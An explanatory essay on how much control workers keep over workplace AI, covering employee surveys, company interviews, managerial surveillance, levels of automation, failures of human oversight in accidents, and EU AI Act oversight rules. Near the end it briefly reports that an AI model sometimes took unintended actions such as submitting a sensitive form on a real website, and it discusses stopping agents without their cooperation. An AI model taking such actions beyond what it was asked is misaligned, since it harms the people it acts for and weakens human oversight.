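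People may want a lot of control over one part of their job and none over another. The planner might enjoy working out how a wet spring will affect hose sales, but be very glad to stop typing hundreds of figures into the factory's system.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Swayamdipta and Zhou (2026) examined which tasks workers find meaningful and which they regard as busywork. They surveyed workers and developers about a representative sample of 171 tasks, then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks that people in the United States do with computers. They found that tasks workers associate with happiness or a sense of agency may be disproportionately exposed to AI.

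If that is right, letting people overrule the AI will not fully make up for what they lose. A planner who liked making forecasts doesn't get that work back by correcting the AI's. But people rated fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks, so the finding depends on how well a language model can predict what workers enjoy. Exposure means only that AI could affect a task. Employers may leave some of these tasks alone, and an employee may enjoy a task more once AI does the dull parts.

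Ranjit and colleagues also found that workers preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers said they emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination. This is partly a disagreement about control, because a strict system leaves less room for the user's own methods.

### Handing work over willingly

Many employees give tasks to AI voluntarily. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model, Claude. People at these companies had built software with AI, and the researchers could classify about 100 pieces of it. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), 80 per cent of these automated something that somebody used to do by hand. Typical examples were updating spreadsheets and chasing documents.

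Some of the builders had never programmed before. A quality inspector at a chemical plant made a program to monitor filtration rates, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account of the interviews on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Senior engineers at a consultancy were glad to spend less time checking technical standards, and salespeople were glad to fill in fewer customer records.

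These people gave up control over each step of a task, but many of them had chosen what to automate. The inspector could presumably change his program or stop using it. His situation would be very different if a manager had installed the same program and told him to follow it, even if his remaining work were identical.

Anthropic's staff have gone much further. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees turned instead to what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing.

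Employees of an AI company are unusually keen on AI and have strong reasons to use their employer's product, so few other workplaces will resemble theirs yet. Still, their behaviour suggests that people don't always want to approve each output. The agents produce so much that checking everything would use up much of the time they save. Monitoring tools give people a different kind of control, closer to a supervisor's than an editor's.

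Figures on how companies use AI are weaker evidence of what workers want. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that in 2025, 77 per cent of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface followed patterns of automation, often delegating the whole task. The companies and their developers set up this automation, and the people who used to do the work may have welcomed it or may have had no say.

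### Who gets the time that AI saves?

Employees may be happy for AI to do a task but want to keep that quiet. One executive in the Anthropic interviews found that staff would not reveal how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the extra ten hours a week walking their dogs. At a law firm, two partners called in an assistant to discuss his use of AI. He thought he would lose his job, but they wanted to know how he had written such good letters. He preferred not to share his method with anyone.

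Both stories come from 虎嗅网, which also gives figures that help explain the secrecy. Of the AI uses whose benefits interviewees described, 55 per cent increased the company's output and 19 per cent cut its costs. Only 7 per cent benefited employees directly, mostly by sparing them tedious work, and 1 per cent gave them more rest. Trattner (2026) argues in *The question behind AI panic*, a Fortune commentary, that workers hide their gains when working faster makes them look replaceable, and that employers need to give them a reason to share.

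An edit button would not solve this problem. The law firm's assistant already had ample control over his AI, but he had no assurance about what his employer would do if it found out. Secrecy also makes AI use look lower than it is, whereas the quota at the Chinese medical-device company made it look higher.

### When a helpful tool becomes a means of control

*From worker empowerment to managerial control* (Monod, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) is an in-depth study of a Chinese firm that gave its salespeople an AI assistant. The assistant automated repetitive tasks and gave them more information about their customers. It seemed designed to empower the salespeople, and at first it did. Over time, managers took it over for their own purposes.

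Managers used an AI sales assistant to monitor salespeople, then to evaluate them and finally to replace them, according to *From worker empowerment to managerial control*, a one-page summary from Temple University's Translational Research Center. The assistant collected a record of every sale it helped with, and managers noticed that they could use it to track performance and enforce compliance.

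Monod and colleagues found no hidden plan behind this. The change happened gradually, as managers realised how much the tool could help them do their own jobs. That makes the case more worrying in one way, because asking the firm at the start what it intended would not have protected the salespeople. An honest answer would have reassured them but soon been out of date.

The salespeople's control over the tool depended on decisions that other people could reverse. The garden-tool company could also weaken its planner's control without changing the software. It might record every change she makes to a forecast, along with her reason, so that engineers can improve the model. If a new manager used those records a year later to rank planners by how often their changes were wrong, she could still override any forecast. But it would be safer for her to stop overriding the ones she was unsure about,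 even though some of those changes would have been right.

A study of one firm can't show how often this happens. Interviews and observation also can't establish what would have happened to the salespeople without the tool, since the firm might have cut sales jobs anyway. But the case does show that good early results are weak evidence of how a system will affect people later, because a company that surveyed its staff three months after the launch could have reported a success.

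In the Gallup survey, 42 per cent of employees said their employer or clients used technology to monitor details of their work, and another 17 per cent didn't know whether they did. Among those who experienced a lot of monitoring, 61 per cent wanted more influence over technology than they had, compared with 45 per cent of those who experienced none. Monitoring may make people want more say, or firms that monitor heavily may also rarely consult their employees.

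Not all workers mind being monitored. An insurance administrator told the interviewers that her supervisor could see when an email was close to its deadline and would ask whether she needed help, which she thought was a really good system. A telecoms technician, whose company recorded how hard he pressed the brake pedal, said he spent his days dealing with "micromanagement systems". The technology is similar in the two cases, which differ largely in how the supervisor uses it.

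Faisal reports that the Anthropic interviews found that pressure from senior management could make employees fear surveillance and job loss, and could turn the experts a project depended on against it. Some of this fear comes from actual monitoring. According to 虎嗅网, some managers began their day with AI-written reports on each employee's workload and errors, and could ask about a dip in a particular hour. Three weeks before Anthropic published the interviews, *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the company had introduced a surveillance tool for employers.

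### How employees exercise their voice

Consultation, in which managers ask employees for their views and then decide, is the mildest form of worker voice. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management, the use of software for managerial tasks such as assigning work or monitoring staff. Almost two-thirds of the firms that used such software reported consulting workers, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *When workplace technology feels like a threat, not a shortcut*.

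That seems high compared with Gallup's finding that 37 per cent of American employees have at least some influence. The surveys covered different countries and used different questions, so they don't contradict each other. But managers may also count a meeting as consultation when the people who attended saw no effect. Such a meeting may help them as little as being asked for an opinion did in the HR experiment.

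Consultation can uncover problems that a project team would miss. According to Nordqvist, workers may know, for example, that customers' requests often fall outside the standard process, that staff can game a target, or that the data behind a recommendation are incomplete. The most common concern among managers in the OECD survey was that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision. The second most common was that they could not follow the software's logic.

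*Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports the most direct test of consultation, carried out in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council members discussed how to design a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. They agreed on designs that, in their own judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

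This counts against the view that every improvement for workers must harm the firm. But the participants judged the designs in a simulation, not after a year of use in a factory. Few people took part, and German firms have long experience with this kind of negotiation. The researchers want larger trials in other countries and industries before anyone relies on the result.

A works council represents the employees of a company or site. In Germany, management must reach agreement with the works council on certain matters, including technology that monitors performance. At one large German telecoms company, agreements with the works council require management to consult it before buying new technology and to set out the company's digital plans for the next two years. They also commit the company to protecting employees' privacy when it uses AI.

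An agreement like that addresses the problem at the Chinese sales firm better than a consultation before the launch would have. If the agreement bars managers from using the assistant's records to evaluate staff, a manager who later wants to use them that way has to reopen the negotiation. Unions can seek the same protection in a collective contract. The protection depends on enforcement, though, and employees may find it hard to tell whether a manager has looked at a report.

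In the OECD survey, 55 per cent of American firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6 per cent in the European countries and 8 per cent in Japan, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and argues for stronger rules. Works councils may partly explain the gap, but privacy law and custom also differ, and Japan's figure is low too.

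Employees can also gain or lose control when a firm redesigns their jobs. In the Anthropic interviews, often the uses of AI that people valued most came with a reorganisation of work. A project manager at a construction company, for example, used to phone every site each morning and write up progress for clients. An AI agent now does this, and he spends the time discussing larger problems with clients. Other companies merged several roles so that one person could handle a customer from first contact to later support.

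These jobs may well be better, with more authority over a complete piece of work. But managers can broaden jobs without giving workers a say in how they change. The interviewees also judged the value of each use themselves, and a firm that has just reorganised a department has some reason to say that it was worth it.

Giving workers a say may do little about some of their reasons for resisting AI. Nordqvist describes a 2025 review of 63 studies by Veronika Cieslak and Carmen Valor, who sort the threats that employees see in new technology into four kinds: added workload, less valuable skills, loss of control, and isolation from colleagues. Giving the planner a vote on the software directly addresses the loss of control. It would help with the other threats only if she and her colleagues could use the vote to win concessions, such as a lighter workload during the changeover or training for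 the work that remains.

### The employers' case

Employers can reply, with some justification, that the people they consult have jobs to protect and that delays hurt the firm and its customers. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper's account of the Anthropic interviews, describes a company where AI compares applications with company policy before a human reviewer checks them. The company wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many cases and planned to cut the next year's new reviewer posts by more than 90 per cent. The reviewers resisted. One manager wondered how to motivate people to do double the work even if they could, and the company considered offering gift cards.

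Reviewers who refuse to double their caseload may be protecting the quality of the checks as well as their own comfort. Some reviewers at this company could finish a case in two minutes and others took more than ten, according to 虎嗅网. An employer could reasonably conclude that the slower ones were using their influence to keep an easy pace, but the quick ones may have been approving whatever the AI suggested. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, human review became less common as output doubled.

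The cost of a delay is also easy to exaggerate. Suppose a system would be useful for T months if it succeeds, and that consultation postpones it by d months. Let p₀ be the chance that it succeeds without consultation and p₁ the chance with it. Employees may also win concessions that leave the firm with only a share k of the original benefit. Setting aside the cost of the meetings, consultation pays for the firm when:

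p₁ × k × (T − d) > p₀ × T

For a system with a useful life of 36 months and a 60 per cent chance of success, a three-month consultation that leaves the benefit unchanged is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success above about 65 per cent. If employees negotiate away a third of the benefit, the chance of success would have to rise to 98 per cent. A few months of discussion therefore pose little risk to the firm compared with the concessions it might make. However, the formula counts only the firm's benefit, and some concessions, such as a lighter caseload, are gains for employees.

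Employers who skip consultation don't always avoid resistance. The Chinese education company made use compulsory for three weeks without serious trouble, but its algorithm saved the salespeople effort. Companies can also remove people who object, and interviewees at five of the 58 firms said their firm had parted with employees who would not adopt AI. Removing them ends the dispute in the employer's favour without showing that the employer was right, and the firm loses what those people knew about the work.

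Delays can have causes other than workers' influence. An accountant in the Anthropic interviews used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' pension contributions have reached the right funds, a job that used to take up to 80 hours. Colleagues liked the prototype, but months later it was still not in use because an outside contractor had to build the official version.

At a law firm, on the other hand, employees did stop a working system. A developer built an AI agent that let lawyers request conflict-of-interest checks in ordinary language, but it moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who ran the checks. The staff objected, and the firm went back to the old process. The lawyers lost a convenience and the staff avoided extra work, so whether the firm was worse off depends on which group handles difficult cases better. The developer built the agent in less than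 a week. When a firm can build a prototype that quickly, it can let the affected employees try it and object to what it actually does before anyone's job changes, as the German workers did with their simulation.

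## When should people keep control over an automated system?

People should keep control over a decision when they can improve it, or when people ought to make it even if a system could make it equally well. A firm can't settle this by asking employees how much control they want, because a bad decision may hurt somebody else, such as a loan applicant or a pedestrian. A firm also has more options than leaving an employee in charge or removing her from the process.

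### Control comes in degrees

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of an automated system into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the garden-tool company, software might collect every shop's sales figures and forecast next month's demand on its own. It might then propose a production plan that takes effect only if the planner approves it, and she would still order the steel and wood herself.

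Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale for the automation of decisions. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help, and at the highest it makes every decision without human input. Most firms have to choose among the levels in between, where a system can suggest one option, carry it out if a person approves, carry it out unless a person vetoes it within a set time, or carry it out and report afterwards. Approval and veto have opposite results when, for example, a factory's planner is off sick. If the plan needs her approval, the factory gets no plan, but if she only has a veto, it gets whatever the system produced.

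Automation changes people's work as well as taking some of it away. The 2000 paper therefore recommends choosing the level of automation mainly by its effect on people's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and skills. The system's reliability and the harm a wrong action could do are secondary criteria.

More automation does not always mean less human control, and a single scale can mislead managers who assume it does. For example, automatic sales data may give the planner more influence over production, because she no longer spends the first week of each month phoning shops.

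### Six tests

Evidence on overrides suggests that a person's judgement adds most when she has information the system lacks. But that advantage may be temporary. A planner who has to make the same correction every month should probably get the missing fact added to the data.

A person who can override an automated system must also be able to tell when it is wrong. In 1979 the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania used their authority to override its automatic safety system and shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full throughout the accident, they concluded that too much water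 was flowing.

Intervening also takes time. A person can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm

When people take over from an automated system, understanding what is happening can take the longest. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The plane crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. According to Elish, the pilots had enough time to recover from the stall by lowering the nose. But they did not understand what was happening, and one of them pulled the nose up.

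The risk of serious or irreversible harm is a reason to have somebody check before the system acts. If the garden-tool company makes 200 too many rakes, it can sell them next year, so it loses little by letting the system act and correcting mistakes later. But it can't take back a trade secret that it has emailed to a competitor. Serious harm doesn't automatically favour a human decision, though, because getting the decision right matters even more when lives are at stake, and the machine may be more likely to do so.

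Many decisions need somebody to answer for them by giving reasons, hearing appeals and correcting mistakes. Software can't take responsibility in this sense. A manager can answer for the system as a whole without approving every output, provided she has the power to change or withdraw the system.

Some choices depend on values, so people cannot settle them by collecting more data. A bank has to decide how many defaults it will accept to lend to people with irregular incomes. People should make such choices, but they can often make them once, as a general policy. The employee using the system may not be the right person to make them. For example, a loan officer's private views about who deserves a second chance are a poor basis for deciding who gets a mortgage.

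The tests of knowledge, ability to spot errors, and time determine whether a person can help, while harm, accountability and values are the reasons it matters who decides. So simply counting how many tests a case passes would lead to bad advice. If a lot is at stake but nobody can help at the moment of decision, people need control at some other point, such as when the firm sets the system's limits or decides whether to use it.

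### Three cases

The table shows how the tests apply to a loan officer whose applicant's file lacks relevant facts, a car about to brake in an emergency, and an AI agent about to email someone outside the firm.

| Test | Loan officer | Emergency braking | AI agent's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person know something extra? | Yes, the missing facts | Rarely | Often, such as the history with a supplier |
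| Can she tell when the system is wrong? | Yes, if the facts clearly change the picture | Rarely before the crash | Yes, if she can see the recipient and check the facts |
| Is there time? | Yes, usually days | No | Usually |
| Is the harm serious or irreversible? | Serious, sometimes reversible | Both | It varies, but she can't unsend the email |
| Must someone answer for it? | Yes, the bank | Yes, mainly the maker for the system and the driver for her driving | Yes, the firm |
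| Does it depend on values? | Partly, in how much risk to accept | Yes, but engineers must settle this in advance | Sometimes, as in how hard to press a late payer |
| Who should decide? | The officer, with a check on her reasons | The system | A person, if the message has serious consequences |

For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany. In the process they describe, software rates each application with a traffic light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, red means they should reject it, and yellow sends it to a risk analyst. One bank adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money easily covered the gap, but it did not fit any existing rating system, so the software would treat him as having no income.

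A loan officer who knows about the severance pay should be able to overrule the rating. But overrides can also do harm. An adviser described colleagues in the credit department who would reject a sound customer because another customer in the same line of business had once defaulted. A bank could allow overrides based on a fact about the applicant, which the officer writes down and a colleague can check, but refuse those based on a bad experience with another customer.

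The yellow light directs analysts to cases where the rating is uncertain. But the man with the severance pay would presumably get a red light, because the software would give a clear but wrong answer. Staff and applicants therefore need their own way to request a manual review. This gets harder when applications move online. One banking expert complained that the online forms had no free-text field where customers could explain their situation.

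With emergency braking, a person has too little time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 13.9 metres every second. Suppose that a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, an automatic system takes 0.2 seconds, and the brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distances are:

driver: 13.9 × 1.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 33 metres

system: 13.9 × 0.2 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 15 metres

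If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead, an automatic braking system stops the car in time, while a human driver would reach the child before starting to brake.

In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car was a Volvo, but Uber's self-driving mode disabled its built-in safety features and left a safety driver to take over in an emergency. According to Elish, the Volvo's own system would probably have stopped the car before it hit the pedestrian, so Uber had given a person a job that a machine in the same car could have done better.

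People still control emergency braking, but mostly in advance. Engineers and regulators weigh needless stops against missed pedestrians when they decide how certain the system must be before it brakes. A driver may also need to cancel a false alarm, for example if the car brakes for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind. This is a reason to let drivers override the system, but a system that waited for their approval would brake too late to be useful.

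The third case is more like the loan than the car. Suppose the garden-tool company's AI agent predicts that a supplier will deliver its wooden handles late, and drafts an email cancelling the £40,000 order. The planner may know that no other supplier can deliver before spring. The agent should need her approval to send the email, because waiting an hour for it would do almost no harm, whereas the supplier could sell the handles to another customer soon after reading the cancellation.

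She doesn't have to approve every message, though. If the agent sends 200 a day and she spends a minute on each, checking them will take three hours and 20 minutes a day, and she will probably start approving them unread. She could approve only the messages that commit money, reveal confidential information or go to someone the company has never dealt with. The agent could send routine questions about delivery dates by itself and keep a record of them.

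### Control that exists only on paper

Organisations often keep a person in the process even when she is unlikely to improve the decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's output and correct it when necessary, although the evidence suggests that people cannot do this as intended. Second, because the policies seem to offer protection, they can legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

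A promise of human review can weaken objections to a flawed system without correcting most of its errors, as an invented example shows. A city wants to buy software that detects benefit fraud, but critics point out that it wrongly flags many honest claimants. The city promises that an officer will review every case, which makes the objection much weaker. But the officer has three minutes per case and sees only the data the software has already used, so most of the errors remain. When an honest claimant loses his benefits, the city and the supplier can both point out that the officer made the final decision.

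Lack of time is a common problem. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases to review and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Clyde (2021) goes further in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, arguing that human review can never keep up with automated decisions. A company with enough reviewers to examine each decision properly could have them make the decisions instead, and would not need the automation.

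Elish is more concerned with what happens to the overseer. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed human error in their headlines, although the control room had given the operators misleading information and managers had ignored problems with the filters for weeks. After the crash in Arizona, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

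Rules can put operators in this position before anything goes wrong. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope with the sudden change, the failure counts as the pilot's, even if the design of the handover made it likely. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the software controls.

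### What can defenders of oversight reply?

People sometimes catch a system's errors, as the child-protection workers in Allegheny County did. Green's evidence is therefore a better argument for testing overseers in each job than for giving up on them. His own proposal, which is compatible with such testing, would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public would review these justifications before an agency could adopt the algorithm. People would keep control, but mostly over the decision to adopt it.

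The claim that oversight legitimises bad algorithms is plausible but hard to test. A survey of policies can't show how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't have promised human review. Some might have bought one anyway without letting anyone overrule it, which would have been worse for people like the man with the severance pay.

Clyde's objection is strongest when reviewers have to look at everything. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and has 50 hours of staff time to review them. It can spend three minutes on each application, or half an hour on each of the 100 that most need it. The second option gives reviewers time to make a phone call or read a document, but it depends on choosing the right 100.

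Overseers can also be useful without correcting many errors. Züger and colleagues draw on Crootof's list of nine roles for people in automated processes, including justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity and slowing a process down. A rejected applicant may value an explanation from someone who can listen to his objections, even if the decision stays the same. But if that is the overseer's main role, the bank should not count her as a safeguard against errors.

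The operator is not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Press reports blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could not have known about the fault. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents, mainly from American press coverage of them, so it can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Her argument is still a good reason for a firm to decide before an accident who is responsible for what, and to make sure that nobody has to answer for something they could not control.

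### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet. High-risk systems include those used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and checking people's creditworthiness, and some safety components of regulated products. Sales forecasting is not one of the listed purposes. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, so the oversight duties would not apply directly to emergency braking. An AI agent that writes to suppliers would not be high-risk merely because it acts by itself.

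The official text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, is mainly about how providers design and supply their systems. People must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
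- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where they consider it disproportionate.

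*Article 26*, also on the Commission's website, covers organisations that use high-risk systems, including employers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

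Informing workers does not give them a say, but *Recital 92* of the AI Act leaves in place any duty to consult them under other laws. The Act also lets countries protect workers more strongly or allow collective agreements to do so, under a provision reproduced in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Banks that use high-risk AI to check creditworthiness must also assess its impact on fundamental rights, according to VDE, a German technology association.

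These articles address some of Green's and Elish's objections because they require more than a person's presence. An employer that had an untrained clerk approve every output would not comply. But neither article limits how many cases an overseer must check in an hour, and knowing about automation bias does not necessarily prevent it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight is still difficult to define and that testing compliance will be complex. An authority could find it much easier to check that a stop button exists than to check whether anyone would press it in time.

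The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product legislation. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which would have made compliance more expensive.

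Even then, the duties will generally apply to systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an older recruitment system for years without having to meet these requirements.

The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies to AI systems in general. Providers and employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

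In the meantime, the EU's data protection law gives loan applicants some protection by restricting decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. Züger and colleagues explain that the European Court of Justice, in a case involving the German credit agency Schufa, ruled that a decision can count as solely automated even if a person takes part, when that person relies heavily on the automated score. A bank therefore can't avoid the restriction by having an officer accept every rating. The restriction matters because the lending software in their study may not count as AI under the AI Act, since it followed rules set by the banks' managers and did not use machine learning.

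### Does stronger AI need more control or less?

As AI becomes more accurate, the case for letting people override individual outputs weakens. Suppose that a share p of a system's outputs are wrong. A reviewer catches a share s of these errors, and each one she catches saves an amount L. She also wrongly changes a share f of the correct outputs, and each of these changes costs C. Leaving aside the cost of her time, her review is worthwhile if:

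p × s × L > (1 − p) × f × C

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the correct outputs, and that a missed error (L) does as much harm as a needless change (C). If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, her review does slightly more good than harm (0.050 against 0.045). If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she does about ten times as much harm as good (0.050 against 0.005). But if a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless change, her review is worthwhile even at 1 per cent (0.100 against 0.050).

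The same formula explains why requiring approval can make sense even for an AI agent that is more accurate than any forecasting system. If the planner wrongly holds back a good email, the result is usually a short delay, but if she lets a bad one through, the company may lose a supplier. Agents can also take many steps before anyone looks at the result, so one early mistake can lead to a series of wrong actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude sometimes took unintended actions, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, although the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

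A firm should not rely only on telling an agent to ask before it acts. It can withhold the technical means to send certain messages or make payments until a person has approved them. People must also be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, and stopping it should leave things in a safe state. If a planner stops the agent after it has cancelled an order for handles but before it has placed a new one, the factory will have no handles. The planner needs to see which steps the agent has completed and which of them she can still reverse.

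A more capable system can also make errors that are harder to find. A fluent email to a supplier may contain a wrong price that looks reasonable, whereas faults in a clumsy email are easier to see. In the formula, s then falls along with p, so there are fewer errors but the planner's review catches a smaller share of them. She will do better if the approval screen shows the contract price next to the price in the email. Software, including another AI system, could compare the two before she sees the email, leaving her to judge things that are not in the records.

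Some reasons for keeping control do not depend on the AI's accuracy, so better AI weakens them less. An agent may predict very well which late-paying customers would pay if threatened with a lawsuit. The company still has to decide whether it wants to threaten a small family shop, and a manager has to answer for that decision if the shop complains. She can decide once, by setting a rule the agent must follow, and revise the rule when an unusual case comes up.

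An agent's record can justify giving it more freedom, but it takes a long record to rule out rare errors. Suppose the planner has carefully checked 500 of its messages and found nothing wrong. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 per cent. At 200 messages a day, that would mean about one bad message a day. The company could accept that for questions about delivery dates, but probably not for cancelled orders.
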